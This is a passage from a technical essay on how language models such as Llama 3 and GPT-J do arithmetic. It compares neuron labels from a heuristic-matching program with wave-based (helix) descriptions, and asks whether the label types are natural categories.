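The wave also passes the test for a second label, "result is even". The program takes the neuron's 45,301 strongest prompts, whose results end in 8, 7, 9, 6 or 0. Three of these five digits are even, and the score is 0.60001, just above the threshold of 0.6. The neuron would be labelled "even" although it responds more strongly to 157 than to 156. A detector for 8 with small random values elsewhere would score only 0.56.

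A score for a single rule therefore can't distinguish a wave from a detector, but scores for several related rules sometimes can. The catalogue lacks a rule for results ending in 7, 8 or 9, on which the wave would score 1.0 and the noisy detector 0.48.

Suppose the logits of the neuron's value vector follow the same wave as its activation. For rules about the result, the program multiplies the two, which gives cos²(2π(s − 8)/10). This product is 1 when the result ends in 8, but also when it ends in 3, because both factors are then −1. The neuron therefore scores 1.0 for "3 modulo 5" and only about 0.5 for "ends in 8", even though its activation and logits both have a period of 10.

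A wave of this kind that peaks at 0 could explain why the multiplication neuron 31/8084 has the labels "0 modulo 5" and "ends in 5" even though it promotes numbers ending in 0. The neuron would get the label "ends in 5" if the negative half of the wave were somewhat stronger than the positive half.

### Three published neurons read as waves

Nikankin and colleagues publish each example neuron's labels and its ten highest number tokens. These lists are enough to check whether a wave could produce the labels, though not to prove that one did.

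Neuron 31/2919 has the labels ".6." and ".64" for addition. Seven of its ten highest tokens end in 63 (163, 363, 63, 063, 963, 263 and 663) and three end in 64. A single wave of period 100 that peaks at 64 would get both labels. It would rank results ending in 64 above all others, which gives a score of 1.0 on ".64". Its next strongest results would be those on either side of 64, which gives a score of about 0.95 on ".6.". The same wave would score 0 on ".63", although 63 is only one away from the peak. Whether the neuron gets ".63" or ".64" therefore depends on a tiny difference in rank.

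The token list suggests a second, faster wave. A wave of period 100 that peaks between 63 and 64 has the value 0.9995 at numbers ending in 63 or 64, and 0.996 at numbers ending in 62 or 65. With values this close, small irregularities in the logits should bring some numbers ending in 62 or 65 into the top ten, but none is there. Adding a wave of period 10 that peaks in the same place would widen the gap between the two pairs.

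Neuron 31/9208 has the labels "240 to 270", "250 to 300" and ".5.", and its highest tokens are the ten numbers from 250 to 259, in the order 254, 255, 253, 256, 250, 257, 252, 251, 258, 259. If this order runs from the highest logit to the lowest, as it seems to, the logits form a smooth bump, falling steadily with distance from 254.5, with 250 as the only exception. A flat category would not explain why 254 comes before 258. The list has neat limits at 250 and 259 partly because it holds only ten tokens, and these are the ten numbers nearest to 254.5.

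The labels also fit a bump better than a sharp detector. In the table, the bump is a neuron that ranks sums only by their distance from 254.5, and the sharp detector is one that responds equally to 250 through 259 and has small random values elsewhere.

| Rule for the result | Score of the smooth bump | Score of the sharp detector |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 270 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 250 to 300 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
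| .5. | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The sharp detector gets none of the published labels. The bump gets both range labels, including "250 to 300", which is a strange description of a neuron that mainly promotes the 250s. It doesn't qualify for ".5.", which requires strong responses in other hundreds too. A wave of period 100 would provide those responses, but adding enough of it to a symmetrical bump would push the score for "250 to 300" below 0.6. The real map must therefore be lopsided or irregular in a way that neither simple curve captures.

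Neuron 29/1647 fits both descriptions badly. Its label for subtraction is "0 modulo 8", but its ten highest tokens are all multiples of 16: 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. Nikankin and colleagues report that no neuron matched a rule with a modulus of 16 or more, even though "0 modulo 16" would be a natural label for this one.

The two facts are compatible because the tokens and the label describe different sets of numbers. Subtractions with operands up to 300 can produce only four of the ten tokens, so the program did not measure the neuron's effect on the other six. A neuron that responded only to multiples of 16 would score about 0.53 on "0 modulo 8", too low to get that label. Neuron 29/1647 must therefore respond to many multiples of 8 that are not multiples of 16.

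A wave of period 8 or 16 would not explain the token list either, since it would raise 16 and 32 as much as 192. Seven of the ten tokens are multiples of 96, which suggests that the neuron responds more strongly to numbers with many small factors. Similarly, the highest tokens for the multiplication neuron 30/9988 are all multiples of 13, but six of them are also multiples of 7, which a pure wave of period 13 would not explain.

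### What four periods leave out

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Of the eleven moduli in the catalogue, only 2 and 5 match one of these periods. The pattern for modulo 4 also repeats every 100 numbers, but the patterns for the other eight (3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 15) don't. For example, 98 is a multiple of 7 but 198 isn't. Waves whose periods all divide 100 have the same values at 98 and 198, so no threshold or product of these waves can separate the two. The linear term can separate them, but it only rises or falls, so it can't supply a cycle of 7.

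Nikankin and colleagues dropped moduli that no neuron matched, so each of the eight presumably matched at least one neuron for some operator. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because random values would score about 0.14 on a modulo 7 rule and 0.09 on a modulo 11 rule. Either the four-period description misses part of these neurons' input, or the neurons respond to particular numbers that happen to share a remainder.

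The helix also accounts for narrow ranges less easily than the period-200 example suggests. Adding 100 to a result leaves all four waves unchanged and shifts only the linear term, so the pre-activation at 165 is exactly halfway between its values at 65 and 265. A simple neuron that is inactive at 65 and 265 must therefore be inactive at 165 too. So a simple neuron using only these four waves and the linear term can't reproduce neuron 24/12439, which responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180.

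Adding either a slower wave or gating would fix this. Kantamneni and Tegmark often found a slower wave, with a period of 200, in the logits that GPT-J's neurons promote. A gated neuron can multiply a term that rises linearly with the result by one that falls linearly, which produces a hump. Llama 3 has gated neurons, so its ranges don't necessarily require slow waves.

The rule "identical operands" needs a wave in the difference a − b. For subtraction, this difference is the result, so the rule can be translated into a wave. For addition, the wave equation has terms only in a, b and a + b, so nothing in it peaks where the operands are equal.

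### Neurons grouped by period

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to joining the two accounts in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which covers months and weekdays as well as numbers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could have found the answer by moving around it.

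The evidence comes from an intervention at layer 18, in which the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never with a month. For example, the state from a question about six months after August produced 14 and sometimes 114. A state made only of waves whose periods divide 100 would produce this error, because it would be the same for 14 and 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place for such small sums.

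To find the neurons responsible, the researchers located the few directions in the internal state that carry the result after layer 18. They then selected the neurons in that layer whose value vectors keep more than 40% of their length when projected onto those directions. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, met this threshold. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all others in the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%.

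When Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum, the 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For each neuron, they searched all periods from 2 to 150 for the circle that best matched its value vector. The best match always had the same period as the neuron's activation. Within a group, each value vector works like an arrow on that circle, scaled by the neuron's activation. These arrows add up to one that points at the result's position on the circle. For 18 + 4, the sum of the period-10 group's arrows points to 2.

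This is direct evidence for waves in a Llama model, where Kantamneni and Tegmark's account was weakest. It also shows why a single neuron's label can be misleading. A neuron whose arrow points halfway between two digits may look like a poor detector for either, even though the group identifies the digit precisely.

The two neurons with period 2 are the easiest to compare with types. Neuron 10297 responds when one number is even and the other is odd. Neuron 1712 responds only when both numbers are even, not when both are odd. Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbors, which have the wrong parity.

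The rule for neuron 1712 is closer to a lookup-table feature, with a condition on each operand, than to the obvious label, "result is even". A neuron active on exactly the sums that meet both conditions, with small random values elsewhere, would score 0.67 on each of "result is even", "first operand is even" and "second operand is even". The program would give it all three labels, none of which is its actual rule.

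In some of the other neurons, each of the gate's two terms responds to a different operand. For questions about the time of day, one term of neuron 8887 responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the other responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons behave this way on questions about hours, days or months. On ordinary addition, both terms respond to both operands in all 28 neurons.

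The study provides limited evidence for connecting the accounts. It covers one layer of one model, and the researchers chose the cutoff for selecting neurons by eye. They think the cutoff excluded neurons with longer periods, because most of the errors involved large operands when they removed the rest of the layer. Neurons with longer periods are the most likely to have range labels. The researchers also didn't run the matching program, so nobody knows which labels the 28 neurons would receive.

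### Which description is more basic

Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account "only a partial view" because, they say, models also use many other features, and heuristics that rely on the Fourier features, across all four operators. In their view, waves are among the features used to build the heuristics, and the heuristics do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that the main evidence for waves at the time came from a model fine-tuned on addition. Naganna and colleagues still use the heuristic types in their 2026 study.

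Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the waves as more basic than the types. They describe a specific algorithm, the Clock, that operates on the helix, and they treat neurons as parts that read from the helix or write to it. They argue that decimal digits are themselves a generalized helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. This would also connect waves with the proposal that typed neurons belong to digit circuits. But they allow that the Clock may be only one method in an ensemble.

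Mathematics alone can't decide between them, because the translation also works in reverse. With x = s − 8, a perfect detector for results ending in 8 is exactly

0.1 + 0.2 × [cos(2πx/10) + cos(2πx/5) + cos(6πx/10) + cos(4πx/5)] + 0.1 × cos(πx)

This sum is 1 when the result ends in 8 and 0 otherwise. Any rule about a remainder can be written as a sum of waves in the same way. In practice, waves and labels differ in how many terms they need. Parity needs one wave or one label. A neuron that responds to 8 and more weakly to 7 and 9 can be described with one wave, while the description by label also needs a list of exceptions. A strict detector for multiples of 13 needs only one label but six waves.

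Correct answers also don't show whether a network's neurons are soft-edged or sharp-edged. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) analyzes idealized networks for modular addition built from cosine waves, square waves (which jump between two values), or both. All of them almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows.

The two accounts agree most on the final step. In both, many neurons each raise the logits of a set of numbers, and the correct answer has the highest total. The Clock account adds only that the numbers in each set are evenly spaced.

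They differ more on what comes before. In the Clock account, earlier MLPs turn the operands' helices into the helix of the sum, which would make the later neurons parts of one procedure instead of separate rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that step in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues' gated neurons are the most concrete candidates for that step so far, since each multiplies one term by another and writes the product to a circle for the sum.

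## Whether the types hold up as natural categories

The heuristic types could be natural categories, like gold, or conventional ones, like "hot day." An atom with 79 protons is gold, one with 80 is mercury, and nothing lies between them. Temperature varies continuously, so people choose where "hot" begins.

Philosophers of science discuss this distinction under the name "natural kinds". Brian Ellis held that real kinds have sharp boundaries. William Wimsatt argued that we have good reason to think something is real if several independent methods detect it. John Stuart Mill thought that members of a real kind share many properties beyond the one that defines it. In his view, white things share only their whiteness, while samples of phosphorus share more properties than chemists have discovered.

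If the types are natural categories, there should be gaps between them. A neuron should also keep its label when the prompts or the method change, and the label should predict something that researchers didn't use to assign it. A lack of gaps alone wouldn't show that the types aren't natural categories. Richard Boyd, who had biological species in mind, accepted kinds with blurred edges if a common mechanism makes their properties occur together.

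### Gaps between the types

The matching program applies a cutoff of 0.6 to a continuous score, so it can label one neuron and not another that behaves almost identically. For example, the rule "result from 250 to 299" fits 50 prompts if each result has exactly one prompt. If a neuron's activation peaks at 253.5 and falls off equally on both sides, its 50 strongest prompts have results from 229 to 278. Of these, 29 fit the rule, so the score is 0.58 and the neuron doesn't get the label. If the peak is at 255.5 instead, the strongest prompts have results from 231 to 280, 31 of them fit, and the neuron gets the label with a score of 0.62.

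Assuming one prompt per result makes little difference. With the real number of additions that give each sum and the catalogue's range of 250 to 300, a peak at 252.5 scores 0.58 and a peak at 254.5 scores 0.62. Neuron 31/9208 is labelled with this range, and its value vector seems to peak at 254.5. If its activation peaks there too, the neuron would lose its label if the peak moved down by two.

Borderline cases would matter little if nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1, because almost any threshold in between would give the same labels. Nikankin and colleagues don't report the distribution of the scores, but they had to trade false positives against false negatives when they chose the threshold, which suggests that there is no wide gap in the scores around 0.6.

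Some of the borders between types also depend on how a rule is written. "Ends in 8" counts as a pattern rule, although it could be written as "congruent to 8 modulo 10", which has the same form as the modulo rule "congruent to 3 modulo 5". The pattern "25." fits the numbers from 250 to 259, and the range "250 to 260" fits those same numbers plus 260. Of the sixteen labeled neurons that Nikankin and colleagues picked at random as examples, at least six have labels from more than one type.

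The gaps between neurons with different periods are clearer. When Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the position of a sum on circles of every period up to 150, the probes worked reliably only for the six periods that also divide their 28 addition neurons into groups. This is better evidence than spikes in a Fourier spectrum alone. But a gap between periods doesn't imply a gap between peaks, and the peak's position determines whether a neuron is labeled for 7 or for 8.

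### How much a score of 0.6 proves

If k of N prompts fit a rule, a neuron with random values scores k/N on average, so the threshold of 0.6 is closer to chance for some rules than for others. The table's third column rescales 0.6 so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, as Cohen's κ does for probes. For a neuron that scores exactly 0.6, the last column shows how many times as likely a fitting prompt is to be on the neuron's list as any other prompt.

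| Rule for the sum | Expected score by chance | Rescaled value of 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 2 modulo 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Ends in 8 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 13.5 |
| 150 to 180 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 25 |
| Ends in 64 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 149 |

A neuron can therefore get the label "even" with only a slight preference for even sums. The parity rule would need a threshold of 0.78 to be as strict as the final-digit rule.

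Parity is even less informative for multiplication. A product is odd only if both operands are odd, so roughly three quarters of products are even. Out of 100 prompts, 75 would fit the rule, and the neuron's list would have 75 places. A neuron that ranked all 25 odd products first would still have to fill the other 50 places with even products, and would score 0.67. If the program worked exactly as the paper describes, every multiplication neuron would get the label "result is even". Nikankin and colleagues show one multiplication neuron, 27/4900, without a label, so the program presumably contained an exception that the description leaves out, as it seems to for division.

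### Labels in equations, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the labels are stable. They gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of multiplications right as equations, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. Accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, rose from 21.0% for equations to 73.3% for code.

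For each format and operator, the researchers ranked neurons on 100 prompts that the model answers correctly. They first estimated every neuron's effect from gradients, then patched the top 2,000 in each layer one at a time. The neurons that ranked highly in all three formats became the shared set, which contains 784 neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B. The three lists agreed most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the least specific to one format.

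Other results, which don't involve the labels, also suggest that the models use common machinery for the different formats. In each model, a linear probe's accuracy first passes 50% at the same layer for all three formats (layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, 18 in the 3B model and 14 in the 1B model). Copying activations between formats, which repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, also repaired about 90% of failed divisions when the activations came from word problems. Results were less regular when the activations came from code, and got worse as the researchers copied more neurons.

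To compare labels, the researchers ran the matching program separately on each format. They then merged the labels into families, so that "result from 150 to 180" and "result from 240 to 270" both count as "result range". They conclude that "shared neurons consistently belong to the same heuristic families across formats". The averages over the four operators are:

| Model | Same families in all three formats | Jaccard similarity, pairs of formats | Jaccard similarity, all three formats |
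|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30.6% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.1% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.7% | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The Jaccard similarity is the number of families that a neuron has in every format compared, divided by the number it has in any of them. It can be high even when exact agreement is rare. For example, a neuron might have the families "result pattern", "result modulo" and "result range" in equations and code, but lose the last one in word problems. Its similarity would be 1 for one pair of formats and 0.67 for the other two pairs, an average of 0.78. Across all three formats it would be 0.67. These numbers are slightly above the averages for Llama-3-8B, yet the neuron wouldn't count as an exact match. A typical shared neuron keeps most of its families and gains or loses about one.

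"Consistently" is too strong, especially because merging labels into families makes agreement easier. For example, a neuron that responded to results around 165 in equations and around 255 in code would count as perfectly consistent. The comparison also covers only neurons that are important in every format, which are presumably the most likely to keep their labels.

The agreement is still well above chance. As a baseline, Naganna and colleagues shuffled the families among the neurons within each format. For Llama-3-8B, they found:

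| Operator | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Exact agreement | Exact agreement, shuffled | Pair similarity | Pair similarity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

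The paper gives two sets of pair similarities, and this table uses the one that averages 0.66 rather than 0.75. For addition, one of the paper's tables has 0.83 and another has 0.70. The two sets differ most for division and addition, where the most neurons lack a label, and hardly at all for multiplication, where every neuron has one. The paper's two tables probably treat unlabeled neurons differently.

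Multiplication has the highest similarity but also by far the highest baseline. If every multiplication neuron automatically gets a label for even results, then "result modulo" is on every neuron's list in every format, so even shuffled lists have that entry in common. This would also explain why all the shared multiplication neurons have a label in all three models. On a scale where shuffled families score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the pair similarities are 0.56 for addition, 0.51 for subtraction, 0.44 for multiplication and 0.37 for division.

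The family counts suggest that labels about the result are more stable than labels about operands. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the count for "result pattern" is 808 in equations, 800 in code and 758 in word problems, while the count for "operand range" is 167, 96 and 175. The 808 can't be a count of neurons, since the shared set has only 784. The table probably counts individual labels, so a neuron with both ".6." and ".64" counts twice. In the 1B model, labels about the result also vary a lot, with "result range" at 92 in equations, 151 in code and 71 in word problems.

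### Labels across operators and methods

A neuron can also be important for several operators. The sets of arithmetic neurons for two operators overlap by 54% on average, and Nikankin and colleagues describe roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons as unique. They seem to have subtracted the overlap from 100%, but the overlap is a share of the two sets combined. If two operators each have 3,200 important neurons, a 54% overlap means they share about 2,240, or 70% of each set.

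If a label such as "result is even" described what a neuron is, it should hold for both addition and subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how often neurons keep their labels from one operator to another. The matching program could change a neuron's label between operators even if the neuron behaved identically. For example, a pure wave of period 10 that peaks at results ending in 8 scores 0.60001 in addition, just enough to pass the test for "even". In subtraction the same wave scores 0.597 and fails, because small results have more prompts than large ones, which makes the final digits slightly less evenly distributed.

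Labels also depend on the method used to assign them. Arora and colleagues tested remainders modulo 2 to 9 partly as a check on false positives, since they saw no general reason for decimal addition to use remainders modulo 3. Only their neurons for parity and for divisibility by 5 had an AUROC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. The parity neuron also met this condition for modulo 4, but this doesn't make it a modulo 4 neuron. A perfect detector of odd sums has an AUROC of 0.83 for sums congruent to 1 modulo 4, because it scores them above all even sums, which make up two thirds of the other sums.

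By contrast, Naganna and colleagues count 596 "result modulo" labels for addition in equations. The different standards probably explain much of this gap. A neuron that scores exactly 0.6 for parity has 60% of the even sums and 40% of the odd ones on its list. If its values carry no further information, its AUROC is 0.6, far below what Arora and colleagues required. For a final digit, the equivalent AUROC is 0.78. The studies also used different versions of the model, ranges of operands and measures of a neuron's activity, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

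Final digits hold up much better under the change of method. Arora and colleagues found at least one strong detector for each of the ten final digits. Final digits also belong to the "result pattern" family, which is the largest in Llama-3-8B. The modulo type looks much less well supported, at least for sums.

### Predictions beyond the definition

The ablation experiments are the main evidence that the labels have predictive value, although some of the effect follows from how the program assigns them. The effect was weakest for multiplication, the operator for which Naganna and colleagues could label every shared neuron, so a high share of labeled neurons does not show that the labels predict much.

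The sixteen random examples that Nikankin and colleagues published suggest that a neuron's label predicts its depth, which doesn't follow from the definition because the matching program doesn't use a neuron's layer. Five of these neurons have labels only about operands, and all five are in layers 16 and 17, at the start of the range that the neuron-level tests covered. Of the eleven with a label about the result, ten are in layer 21 or later. If labels were unrelated to depth, the five operand neurons would all be among the six earliest of the sixteen in only about one in 700 samples, though sixteen neurons are a small sample.

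This fits what Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, where the neurons' inputs change at layer 19 from waves in the operands to waves in the sum. The two studies used different models and described the neurons differently, but both suggest a division between neurons that respond to operands and those that respond to the result. The catalogue's other distinction, by kind of rule, shows no such pattern, since range, modulo and pattern labels are mixed together among the later neurons. The division between operands and result therefore seems more natural than the division by kind of rule.

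Feucht and colleagues put waves to a more demanding test of prediction. They trained their probes only on plain additions, then used the resulting directions to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "What is four months after March?", the model first computes 7, for July. Moving the internal state to the positions for 6 on the circles should make it answer June. Across all the tasks, such changes shifted the model's probabilities towards the intended answer. The researchers had to make the change ten times as large as the original signal, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation.

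No one seems to have tried the equivalent with types. Researchers could label neurons using plain equations, then check whether the neurons labeled "result is even" matter more in questions about months when the sum is even than when it is odd. A positive result would be stronger evidence than the existing ablations, because the program would not have used the month questions to assign the labels.

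### Grouping neurons without preset types

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often impose human abstractions on a model, and that their own definitions of the types have this limitation.

The closest attempt so far at the method they hope for, one without human bias, is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Shilov and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages of ordinary text and used gradients to find the five neurons in each layer that most affected the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities without specifying in advance what those communities should do.

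To test a community, the researchers removed its neurons and checked whether the model's predictions changed. They also kept those neurons and removed nearly all the others in the same layers, to see whether the predictions stayed the same. One of the thousands of communities is for addition and has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. Given the text "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model assigns 88% probability to the correct next word, "three". Without the eight neurons, its top answer is "four". Another community, with 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, is for multiplication and division. The model uses it for written products, for factoring 799 into 17 and 47, and for converting kilometers into miles.

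These communities correspond to operations, with no sign of a split into ranges, remainders and digit patterns. But the method groups neurons that work together rather than neurons that are alike, so this isn't evidence against the types. On "226 - 68 =", a neuron for results from 150 to 180 and a neuron for results ending in 8 should both be active, so they could easily end up in the same community. The method also records only five neurons per layer for each passage, fewer than the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept. At each setting of the algorithm, a neuron can belong to only one community, which Shilov and colleagues say may not match the model's organization.

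Shilov and colleagues used a different method from Feucht and colleagues, and their results support the earlier identification of 28 neurons. For each task, they listed the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the largest estimated effect. The list for plain addition contained 17 of the 28. The lists for hours, months and weekdays, which had smaller reference sets, contained 20 of 26, 13 of 16 and 14 of 15. This is the kind of agreement between methods that Wimsatt asked for, but it confirms only which neurons matter, not how they divide into periods.

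Researchers could test the types directly by grouping neurons with similar heat maps, without using a catalogue, and checking whether the groups match the types. No study of this kind appears to have been published, and no one seems to have compared types and waves directly on the same neurons. A fair comparison would use the same number of adjustable values for both descriptions. Researchers would fit each description on some pairs of operands, use it to predict the neurons' activations on the rest, then put the predicted activations into the model and compare its accuracy under the two descriptions. They would also have to include multiplication and division, since most of the work on waves concerns addition.

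### What a coarse label can still do

A category can be useful without being natural. "Hot day" has an arbitrary boundary, but it still helps to predict how much water people drink. Nikankin and colleagues used their labels to pick out neurons that matter for a prompt, given only its operands and result. The labels are also much shorter than the alternative, a wave equation with 27 fitted numbers for each neuron in GPT-J, and a reader can check a label such as "result from 150 to 180" against a heat map.

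The labels are much less suitable for counting neurons. The share of neurons with a label depends heavily on the catalogue of rules, and the number of parity neurons found in a model would depend just as heavily on the threshold.
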